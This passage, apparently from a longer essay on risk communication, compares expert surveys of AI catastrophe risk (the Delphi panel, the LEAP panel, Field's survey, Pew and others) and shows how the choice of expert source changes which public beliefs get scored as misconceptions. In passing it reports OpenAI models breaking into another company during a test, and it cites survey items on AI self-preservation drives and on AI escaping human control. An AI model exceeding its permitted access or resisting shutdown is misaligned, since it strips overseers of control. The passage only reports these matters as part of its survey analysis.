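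The Delphi panel also considered who should act, a question on which surveys of technical researchers often provide little information. According to the team's summary of the new paper, the experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, and held developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it most responsible for reducing the danger. A voter's diagram needs this information because voters can influence some of those bodies. When the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, every risk fell, but five stayed above 10%, including the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk from power centralisation.

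### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month and treats policy specialists as a separate group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the panel was meant to include the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Its designers therefore looked for prominence, which is easier to measure than knowledge of how a catastrophe might happen.

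The table shows how LEAP found candidates for each of its four expert groups. The numbers come from LEAP's *Wave 2* survey, which 277 experts answered in August and September 2025.

| Group | Main ways of finding candidates | Respondents | Share of experts | Weight after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors; authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences | 63 | 23% | About 25% |
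| Industry staff | Contributors to leading AI models; employees of heavily funded AI companies | 57 | 21% | About 25% |
| Economists | Highly cited authors on AI and technology; members of a US panel of economists; people who attend economics conferences on AI | 60 | 22% | About 25% |
| Think-tank staff | Researchers at institutions prominent in AI policy | 97 | 35% | About 25% |

People invited to the LEAP panel could recommend others, who had to meet a set of criteria. LEAP also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and reports their answers separately. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasts earn prizes.

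Think-tank staff were the most willing to join, with about 11% of those on the researchers' list taking part, compared with 3.5% of industry staff. The group is varied and includes people from Brookings, a general policy institute; Epoch AI, which studies technical trends; and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Few of them are likely to have run an emergency service or inspected a factory. The panel is therefore better evidence of how AI policy researchers think than of how a disaster agency would.

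A pooled "expert median" depends on the mix of experts on the panel. Suppose, using invented figures, that 45% of the computer scientists, 50% of the industry staff, 30% of the economists and 70% of the think-tank staff put some risk above 5%. If every respondent counts equally, 51.5% of the panel is above 5%, so the median is too. If the four groups count equally, the share is 48.75% and the median falls to 5% or below, even though no one's estimate has changed.

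Murphy and colleagues use equal weights, so the large number of think-tank staff does not give that group extra influence. They also adjust for age, experience, gender, education, continent, employment at a leading AI company and links to effective altruism. The adjustment for effective altruism matters most for forecasts of catastrophe. In the first wave, 28% of the experts who responded had such links, twice the share among those invited. Reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the results, but the first three waves were about AI progress, science and adoption, so the adjustment might still matter for a question about mass death.

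Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of four professional groups on 68 forecasts about AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. They conclude that the four groups expect much the same future, although individuals within each group disagree widely. The results give little support to the popular idea that economists doubt AI and company staff believe in it.

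But each group is small, so a moderate difference could go undetected. More importantly, two people can agree about how fast AI will improve and disagree about whether it will kill anyone, as the follow-up to the 2022 tournament showed. So LEAP's early waves can't show that the choice of profession doesn't matter for a model of catastrophe.

The panel's record on technical progress is also mixed. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that a system from OpenAI reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel evidently underestimated the speed of progress even though it included economists and think-tank staff as well as technical researchers.

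### The catastrophe forecasts of Wave 9

LEAP asked directly about catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using the 2022 tournament's definition. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the experts' figures for both scenarios. The Greek news site insider.gr, reporting on a Bloomberg article, adds overall figures for both groups, which apparently don't assume any particular pace of progress.

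| Catastrophe from AI by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, overall | Experts, rapid progress | Superforecasters, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

The same article reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled under rapid progress. That would put the superforecasters' estimate at about 5% by 2100, half the experts' figure.

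The 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 is not comparable with the new 10% and 2%, because the tournament did not ask participants to assume any pace of progress. Depending on which new figure was used, a comparison would wrongly suggest that experts' fear had hardly changed or had fallen sharply.

A person's overall estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe depends on how likely they think each pace of AI progress is, as well as how dangerous they think it would be. For example, someone might put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we ignore anything in between, their overall estimate is 6% if they think the two are equally likely, but 2.8% if they give rapid progress only a one in ten chance.

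Even the overall figures are hard to compare over time, because the 12% came from AI specialists alone, while economists and think-tank staff account for half the weighting in the 5%. The fall may reflect a change in opinion, a change in who answered, or both. The superforecasters' figures, 2.13% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026, are easier to compare because both studies recruited from the same small community. They suggest little change in opinion despite four years of rapid AI development.

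The conditional figures are more useful than the overall ones for drawing a diagram because they describe how one box, capability gains, relates to the outcome. The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. However, as with the conditional trees, the link need not be causal, a limit of such forecasts that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also notes. Rapid progress may simply coincide with fiercer competition between companies and less watchful governments.

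The panellists' written reasons support at least part of the causal reading. Panellists with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it gives policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Policy specialists may have more to add to this dispute than anyone else on the panel, because it concerns how institutions would respond.

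Participants named several routes to mass death, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and an AI system out of human control. One participant with a low estimate thought the most plausible routes would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. This complicates the diagram's final box. If a government launches missiles after an AI system wrongly reports an attack, one coder might call the result an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear war.

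The panel's answers depend on which catastrophes people attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to disaster, while others treated pandemics and wars as largely separate dangers.

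### The smaller harm event

Wave 9 also included a question about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's median was much lower. Superforecasters therefore thought this event more likely than the experts did, although they thought the far larger catastrophe less likely. They seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that one would grow into a global disaster.

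Both groups gave such an event, if it ever happens, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying this by the experts' 62% gives about 15%. The Delphi panel's figures look much higher. If its 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers the figure, and the Delphi study counted intangible harms that LEAP left out. But LEAP's threshold was only 50 deaths instead of a million. Two mixed panels of about 270 experts thus seem to differ a good deal about the next few years, and their makeup is probably only part of the reason.

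Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. An official deciding which services need backups would find this ranking more useful than the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to legal powers that the EU was about to gain and to Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back a model. Those who expected a later one replied that voluntary restraint makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release. Both sides drew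 on knowledge of institutions, and their forecasts will be easy to check within a few years.

In another forecast, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies among today's leading economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Whether this risk belongs in the diagram depends on the outcome the model-builder has chosen.

The panel answered in early June, before OpenAI revealed in late July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Communicators who quote the figures should therefore give their date.

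### A mistake in the wording

An error in LEAP's first report shows how easily a reader can misunderstand a forecast. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that LEAP had instead asked its panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened.

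The two numbers can be far apart. Adapting one of titotal's examples, suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to call progress rapid anyway. Her average forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP's scoring rule rewards this answer, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%. No one can infer her beliefs from the 36% either, because a person with different beliefs about progress and about the panel could give the same number. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question without noticing, and one superforecaster later said that he had.

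The institute asked experts to predict how the panel would vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the votes can be counted and the forecasts scored. It corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal accepts that the mistake does not undermine the rest of the report. However, copies with the old wording are still in circulation, and a figure quoted from one of them will look like a probability.

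LEAP's forecast of artificial general intelligence is based on the same kind of question. The panel defined it as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median experts' date as 2050. This is the date by which they expect most panellists to agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. An expert with exactly these views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so quoting the date alone makes the panel sound more confident than it is.

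The scenario descriptions can also mislead. A commenter on titotal's post noted that even the first wave's "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, with occasional human help. Wave 9's slow scenario appears to be the same. If so, the 2% is not an estimate of the danger in a world where AI stops improving.

### A panel and an appointed committee

An appointed committee can also combine technical and policy knowledge in a written assessment. The best-known example on AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its second full edition came out in February 2026. Governments and international organisations, including the United Nations and the European Union, nominated its advisory panel, rather than choosing people by citations or employer. Independent specialists wrote the text,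 chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The committee's members have official standing that LEAP's panellists lack, and they come from more countries. More than 60% of LEAP's first respondents lived in North America. Governments may also find it easier to act on a text if their own nominees advised on it. But governments may nominate people whose views suit them, and a committee's chair and writers have more influence than any single LEAP panellist. Bengio is openly worried about the danger, and the International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), reports that he has compared the current path of AI development to Russian roulette. Model-builders who rely on the text should know who led the work, though his views are not evidence that the text is slanted.

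The committee and the panel also record disagreement differently. On loss of control, the report describes expert opinion as ranging from people who find the scenario implausible to people who think it likely, and gives no combined probability. Readers can see what the dispute is about and follow the references, but they can't tell whether "some experts" means three people or half the field. LEAP publishes the spread of its panellists' forecasts, so readers can see how many hold each view, but its summaries of their reasons mostly leave out how many people gave each one.

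A committee's text is easier to turn into a causal diagram, because its writers have to explain how one event leads to another and which evidence supports the link. They also have to agree on wording, which can make a sharp dispute look like general uncertainty. LEAP's members don't have to agree, and the institute can question them again a month later. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast AI's impact on society in both 2025 and 2026, about a quarter changed their forecast by more than one point on a ten-point scale. A committee that publishes once a year would miss some of these changes, and its readers could not tell which members had changed their minds.

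## How the choice of source changes which lay beliefs count as misconceptions

When expert sources disagree about AI catastrophe, the same interview transcript can be scored differently depending on which source's reference model is used. Existing surveys are detailed enough to show how much the scoring can differ, first for beliefs and then for probabilities.

### Scoring nine beliefs

Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He based the statements on 42 interviews with AI experts conducted by another researcher, Vael Gates. A large language model extracted the main objections to worrying about AI, and Field rewrote the top nine as statements of belief. Members of the public make some of the same claims as these experts, for example that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly.

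Suppose a coder turns these answers into a scoring key by treating a statement as a misconception if a group's average is below 2.5, as correct if it is above 3.5, and as unsettled otherwise. The table applies this rule to Field's averages for safety researchers (his name for people who work on alignment and related problems), academics and industry staff. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

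| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86, misconception | 3.18, unsettled | 2.93, unsettled | Mixed |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 4.29, correct | 3.29, unsettled | 3.21, unsettled | Value judgement |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57, correct | 2.40, misconception | 2.29, misconception | Prediction |
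| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57, unsettled | 3.09, unsettled | 3.50, unsettled | Prediction |
| 5. Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57, misconception | 3.27, unsettled | 3.57, correct | Prediction |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29, misconception | 2.93, unsettled | 2.71, unsettled | Prediction |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71, correct | 3.35, unsettled | 3.36, unsettled | Prediction |
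| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14, misconception | 2.29, misconception | 1.86, misconception | Mixed |
| 9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71, correct | 3.95, correct | 3.71, correct | Value judgement |

The three groups give the same label to only three statements, the fourth, eighth and ninth. Two others get opposite labels from different groups. The claim that catastrophic risks are overstated is wrong according to the safety researchers but right according to industry staff. The claim that existing methods can produce AGI is right according to the safety researchers but wrong according to the other two groups.

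An interviewee might think that existing methods will never lead to AGI, that people can always turn AI systems off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. If safety researchers are the source, a coder records all three beliefs as misconceptions. If industry staff are the source, the coder records two as correct and leaves the one about turning systems off unscored. If academics are the source, the coder records one as correct and the other two as unsettled. A message for this person would have to correct all three beliefs in the first case and none in the other two.

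The sceptical answer about existing methods also has some support outside Field's sample. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys predate the AI systems of mid-2026, and the same people might answer differently now. A scoring key that depends on a technical forecast goes out of date, so its labels can't simply be reused a year later.

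### How firm the labels are

The cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.5 are arbitrary. With stricter ones, where a statement counts as a misconception only below 2 and as correct only above 4, both reversals disappear. The safety researchers still label five of the nine statements: the first, fifth and sixth as misconceptions, and the second and ninth as correct. Industry staff label only the eighth, as a misconception, and the academics label none.

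Under the stricter rule, the sources no longer contradict each other outright, but they differ in how many errors they find. A coding key based on academics' answers would contain no errors to look for, while one based on safety researchers' answers would contain three. This is partly because safety researchers agree with one another more, which pushes their averages towards the ends of the scale, while the averages of a large and divided profession stay near the middle. A method that turns agreement within a source into a standard for outsiders will therefore find the most public ignorance when the source is a small community of like-minded people.

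Field's averages are consistent only with groups of seven safety researchers, 14 industry staff and about 55 academics. In a group of seven, a one-point change in one person's answer moves the average by 0.14. If one safety researcher had been one point less confident in existing methods, the average for the third statement would have been 3.43 and its label would have been "unsettled". If one industry respondent had agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated, that average would have been 3.50, which is also unsettled. So each reversal in the table depends on one person's answer.

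The fourth statement is just as fragile, in the other direction. It is now unsettled under every source, but it would become a misconception under the safety researchers' ratings if one of them rated it a point lower, and correct under the industry respondents' ratings if one of them rated it a point higher.

The differences of opinion are more reliable than the labels based on them. Safety researchers and industry staff differ by two points on whether risks are overstated. If both groups varied as much as the whole sample did, that gap is about 3.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The seven safety researchers' answers about turning systems off add up to 9, and the lowest possible total is 7, so none of them can have agreed. Almost any reasonable labeling rule would give the same label there, though a different seven researchers might have answered differently.

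A coder who reads "unsettled" as "nobody knows" would miss that many specialists are sure of their answer. An average of 2.93 might come from 55 academics who all chose the middle of the scale, or from a group in which many strongly agree and many strongly disagree. Field's sample was closer to the divided group. Across all respondents, the standard deviation for the statement about turning systems off was 1.32, close to the 1.41 that an even spread over the five options would give. About 35% of the whole sample agreed with the statement.

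### Beliefs that a coder should not score

The second and ninth statements are value judgements, so a coder should not score them. They account for two of the safety researchers' four "correct" labels and for the academics' only label other than "misconception".

The first and eighth statements also mix a factual claim with a priority. In the first, "too far away" is a forecast, but "worth worrying about" depends on how much a person cares about distant events. In the eighth, specialists can say whether safety work slows progress, but calling the time wasted assumes that faster progress would have been better. A questionnaire should split each into two items and score only the factual one.

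The fifth statement is a vague prediction because it doesn't specify whose estimate of the risk is "overstated". Field cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. A person who thinks the chance is 5% could agree or disagree with the statement, depending on whose estimate they have in mind, so two respondents with the same beliefs might get opposite marks.

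Field classes the third, fourth, sixth and seventh statements as technical. If a coder keeps only those, the safety researchers' key has two correct beliefs and one misconception, while the other groups' keys have one item, the misconception that existing methods can produce AGI. The profession at large would then have no agreed answer on most of what a communicator might want to tell the public about AI catastrophe.

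Experts' answers also varied with when they thought people should build AGI, which Field asked in the same survey. Ratings of the statement about turning systems off averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between academics and safety researchers. So even a panel made up entirely of machine-learning academics could count a lay belief as a misconception or not, depending on when, if ever, its members wanted AGI built.

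Experts also describe each other's views as misconceptions. Field asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly, another the idea that AI will eventually destroy humans, and a third the belief that catastrophe is impossible. One respondent thought people mistakenly look for the danger in rogue AI rather than in slow harm to society, such as growing inequality. A team that asked a panel like this to list the public's errors would get contradictory answers.

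### Scoring a probability

The 2022 tournament provides a second test, because its organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

Whether 2% is a misconception depends on how far a lay estimate may stray from the source. One simple rule compares odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

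odds = p / (1 − p).

Suppose a coder accepts any lay estimate whose odds are between half and twice the source's. The public's estimate of 2% would count as a misconception if the source were the superforecasters, who said 0.38%, because its odds are more than five times theirs. It would be acceptable, though slightly low, if the source were the tournament's AI experts, who said 3%.

The table also scores two other lay estimates. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15% in one of its earlier US surveys. The other estimate comes from the tournament's public sample, which also answered a second version of the question.

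| Lay median for extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Tournament's AI experts (3%) | Machine-learning researchers (5%) | Summit attendees (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, college graduates asked for a percentage | 5.3 times too high | Acceptable | 2.6 times too low | 16 times too low |
| 15%, earlier US survey | 46 times too high | 5.7 times too high | 3.4 times too high | Acceptable |
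| 1 in 30 million, college graduates asked for odds | 110,000 times too low | 930,000 times too low | 1.6 million times too low | 10 million times too low |

The last two columns also show how a coder could wrongly mark a belief as a misconception. The machine-learning researchers were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the summit attendees were asked about both outcomes from any cause. Someone can consistently give AI extinction a 2% chance and the summit's much broader outcome a 25% chance. A coder who used either column's figure to mark the 2% as too low would be comparing answers to different questions. This mistake is easy to make because people quote all the expert survey results as "the risk from AI".

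Even the two columns that share a question lead to different conclusions about the college graduates. A communicator who relied on superforecasters would try to lower the graduates' estimate, while one who relied on the tournament's AI experts would leave it alone. The conflict is sharper for 2030. The graduates' median was 0.001%, which is ten times the superforecasters' figure and one-twentieth of the experts', so the first communicator would try to lower it and the second would try to raise it.

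Widening the tolerance has limited value. If a lay estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the 2% estimate would pass when judged against either superforecasters or experts. But so would any answer between 0.3% and 3.7%, including some that almost nobody would regard as the same belief.

### What a lay percentage measures

The same people gave the estimates in the first and third rows of the table. In the follow-up, the organisers gave the graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. They then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

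Changing the format moved the public's estimate by far more than any two sources differ, so it can turn an overestimate into an underestimate without anyone learning anything. The follow-up changed both the use of odds and the list of rare events, and it isn't clear which mattered more. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and lightning, and percentages for elections and rain, so each format may suggest a different range of sensible answers.

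The organisers gave the odds version of the question only to the public. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both answers to the percentage version, and nobody knows how much they would have changed with the odds version. Until someone tests that, a study should at least ask its lay sample the question in the form its source answered.

Which lay beliefs count as misconceptions also depends on how the survey answers are summarized. In the earlier US survey, the median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A message for the typical respondent could start from either number. By the rule above, 1% is 2.6 times too high if the superforecasters are the reference and three times too low if the tournament's experts are.

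Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's broader results with its organisers, notes that the public survey did not collect people's reasons for their answers. This limits the use of the 2% figure, since the mental models approach aims to find out why people believe what they do. One graduate may have reached 2% by imagining a war against robots and another by halving a number from a newspaper, and correcting the percentage would not change how either of them thinks about the risk.

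Some lay answers look doubtful even without expert answers to compare them with. The graduates' median year for human extinction was 2500, but their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, which would take only about 70 years to reach at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. Even a steep fall in fertility would not reconcile the two answers. The comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. The specialists' answers also fit together badly, though less so. At present birth rates, the number of births before the superforecasters' extinction date would be more than three times their estimate, and for the experts it would be about four times.

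### Where the sources agree

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public gave LEAP's smaller harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI by the end of 2050) a 35% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The experts' odds were three times the public's, and the superforecasters' were 4.3 times the public's. A coder would therefore classify the public's belief as an underestimate whichever group was the reference.

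A communicator could reasonably tell people that specialists and proven forecasters both think a serious accident is more likely than not. Doing so doesn't require deciding which group to believe or taking a view on extinction.

Whether the 35% counts as a misconception still depends on the tolerance, since a coder who allowed a tenfold difference in odds would accept it. Agreement between the groups also doesn't prove they are right. But this forecast is easier to check than one about extinction, because the event could happen within a few years.

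Taken with the tournament, the result also suggests that the public is not always more alarmed than superforecasters. The college graduates surveyed in 2022 thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as the superforecasters did, while LEAP's public respondents thought a deadly accident much less likely than LEAP's superforecasters did. These were different samples four years apart, but a general claim that people worry too much, or too little, would still be wrong about one of the two events.

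### Surveys that compare experts with the public

Many readers will learn of the gap between experts and the public from general opinion surveys, which seldom mention catastrophe. The best known is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares the views of 5,410 randomly selected US adults with those of 1,013 experts. A news account, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), reports the figures that drew the most attention. Of the experts, 56% expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. Only 15% of experts are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of adults.

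The 39-point gap may partly reflect who chooses to work on AI, not just what the public doesn't know. Pew defined its experts as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had presented at conferences. These people chose their field, just as the machine-learning researchers in other surveys did. The odds that an expert expects a positive impact are 56 to 44, about six times the odds for an ordinary adult, which are 17 to 83. If optimists were six times as likely as everyone else to go into AI, the whole gap would appear even if working on AI had taught nobody anything about its effects.

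The result also depends on the mix of experts. Pew Research Center found that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In a sample drawn from just these two groups, most experts would have little or no confidence only if more than about 52% of the sample came from universities. Pollsters normally correct for an unbalanced sample by weighting the answers to match the population, but Pew could not do this for its experts because no definitive source describes the population of AI experts. Pew says that its expert results represent only the people who responded, so the experts' 56% describes 1,013 people, while the public's 17% is an estimate for the whole adult population.

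The gap also depends on the question. Pew found experts and the public much closer on control and regulation. Both wanted more personal control over AI, and both worried that government rules would not go far enough. Judged against these experts, the public would be badly mistaken about AI's effects but quite sensible about the need for laws, although its support for laws presumably rests on its beliefs about those effects.

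Other definitions of an expert produce different gaps between experts and the public. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* sets a national survey of US adults alongside a global canvass of experts, which the centre calls non-scientific. Both groups put privacy first among the areas where they expected AI to do more harm than good by 2040. A study by Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 40.9%, saw a great deal of both, compared with 21.2% of the public. Asking people whether they are more concerned or more excited can't capture that view, and may make scientists look more optimistic than they are.

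O'Donovan and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, and analysed 4,260 replies from around the world. They compared the answers with surveys of the British public from the year before. As in Pew's results, the AI researchers were more hopeful than the public. Among the researchers, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, against 57% of the public. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups had the same top three, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime.

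The researchers also answered an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, behind malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a correction to the prominence of extinction in public debate. It is a good reason not to describe extinction as the field's main concern, but it does not show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

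The 3.4% also depends on how answers were coded. The same table has separate entries for alignment and control (4.0%) and for human disempowerment (1.0%), and some expert models of existential catastrophe would include both. If no answer was coded under more than one of the three headings, their combined share is 8.4%.

Suppose an interviewee in a mental models study says that fake news is what worries her about AI. A coder using a reference model that ends in mass death would probably mark this as peripheral, or as a sign that she has missed the point. But she has named one of the field's most common worries, judging by the views of 4,000 AI researchers. The coder's label is fair only if she was answering a question about catastrophe.

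### The objection from the deficit model

Critics of science communication use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people mistrust a technology because they lack knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will change their minds. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, scientists and policymakers have often explained mistrust of other technologies this way, although social research shows that this explanation is flawed.

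The sociologist Brian Wynne described a case that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, when rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Government scientists told sheep farmers that the contamination would pass within weeks, because they assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which hold on to it. But the hill soils were acid and peaty, so the grass kept taking up caesium, and restrictions on selling the sheep lasted for years. Farmers who correctly doubted the official forecast would have scored badly against the scientists' model.

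In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that when experts judged how risky an activity was, their answers followed the number of deaths it causes each year. Lay people's answers depended more on other things, such as whether the activity could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. A person who calls AI riskier than driving, though cars kill far more people, may therefore know the death tolls and mean something else by "risk".

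The objection goes further for AI catastrophe, because specialists dispute the facts too. If a team bases its answer key on one group of specialists, it counts members of the public who agree with the excluded specialists as holding misconceptions. An official may then read the published share of people with misconceptions as a case for public education, though the figure doesn't show that it stems from a disagreement among experts.

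If safety researchers are the source, the belief that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI counts as a misconception. Yet 35% of the experts in Field's sample agreed with it, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. A study that found the same percentages among the public might report them as a measure of ignorance.

Field applies something close to the deficit model to the experts themselves, suggesting that their scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Among respondents who knew the concept of scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. His explanation may be partly right, but his own test gives it little support, since a short reading hardly changed anyone's mind. Better information often fails to close gaps between experts and the public too.

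O'Donovan and colleagues add a reason to doubt confident specialists, citing evidence from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If so, a research team that wants a clear and consistent expert model will be drawn towards the people one step removed.

### What the method's authors can answer

The developers of the mental models approach reply that their open interviews let lay people add to the expert model. The approach also leaves room for beliefs that are not errors. Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues (1999), in *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems*, list the categories of the original radon study, which kept valuations apart from misconceptions. They add that comparing expert and lay models can help experts understand why citizens are or aren't alarmed about a risk. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the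 method's founders, wrote a history of risk communication in 1995 that ends with treating the public as partners.

The second reply is that some beliefs are false, and being too polite to say so harms the people who hold them. If a homeowner thinks radon contaminates a house permanently, any critic of the deficit model would presumably want that belief corrected.

Both replies work well for radon. Lazo and colleagues report that a single physicist drew the radon diagram and other experts then agreed with it, so correcting the homeowner did not mean taking sides. The method's founders knew that expert disagreement was a problem. Lazo and colleagues suggest that researchers should perhaps approach concepts differently when experts disagree about them. Granger Morgan planned an intensive survey of leading ecologists on one such subject, the effects of climate change on ecosystems, instead of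 relying on one person's diagram.

Neither reply settles the matter for AI. Open interviews can add boxes that the experts forgot, but when a lay belief conflicts with an existing box, researchers still judge the belief against the expert model. The appeal to plainly false beliefs covers only those that every competent specialist would reject, and hardly any of Field's nine statements qualify. Studies that score beliefs on which the candidate sources differ are therefore still open to the charge of treating a dispute as a lack of knowledge. Researchers can reduce the damage by naming the source in the label and reporting the share of people who disagree with alignment researchers instead of the share who are mistaken.

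The critics' case also has limits. Cumbrian farmers knew their soil from long experience, but the public has no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Lay knowledge is more likely to be useful about the earlier boxes in the diagram. For example, an office worker may know better than a machine-learning researcher how carelessly a company hands decisions to software.

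Researchers can also compare mental models without judging any of them wrong. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) describes interviews in New Zealand with 11 scientists, 10 people with some scientific background and 10 lay people. Participants wrote down what they saw as sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science, grouped them and could draw links between the groups. Scientists used the language of formal models and likelihood, while lay people wrote more about control and safety. The study treats both perspectives as information for people who write warnings.

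It also distinguishes crises, when people have to act quickly and one-way messages are suitable, from preparation and recovery, when there is time for discussion. The emergency official and the voter differ in much the same way. During a blackout that began with an AI system, the official can tell people what to do without hearing their theories about machine goals. A voter weighing a law on AI development has time to learn that specialists disagree about whether people could always turn a dangerous system off.

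## Building an expert model when the sources disagree

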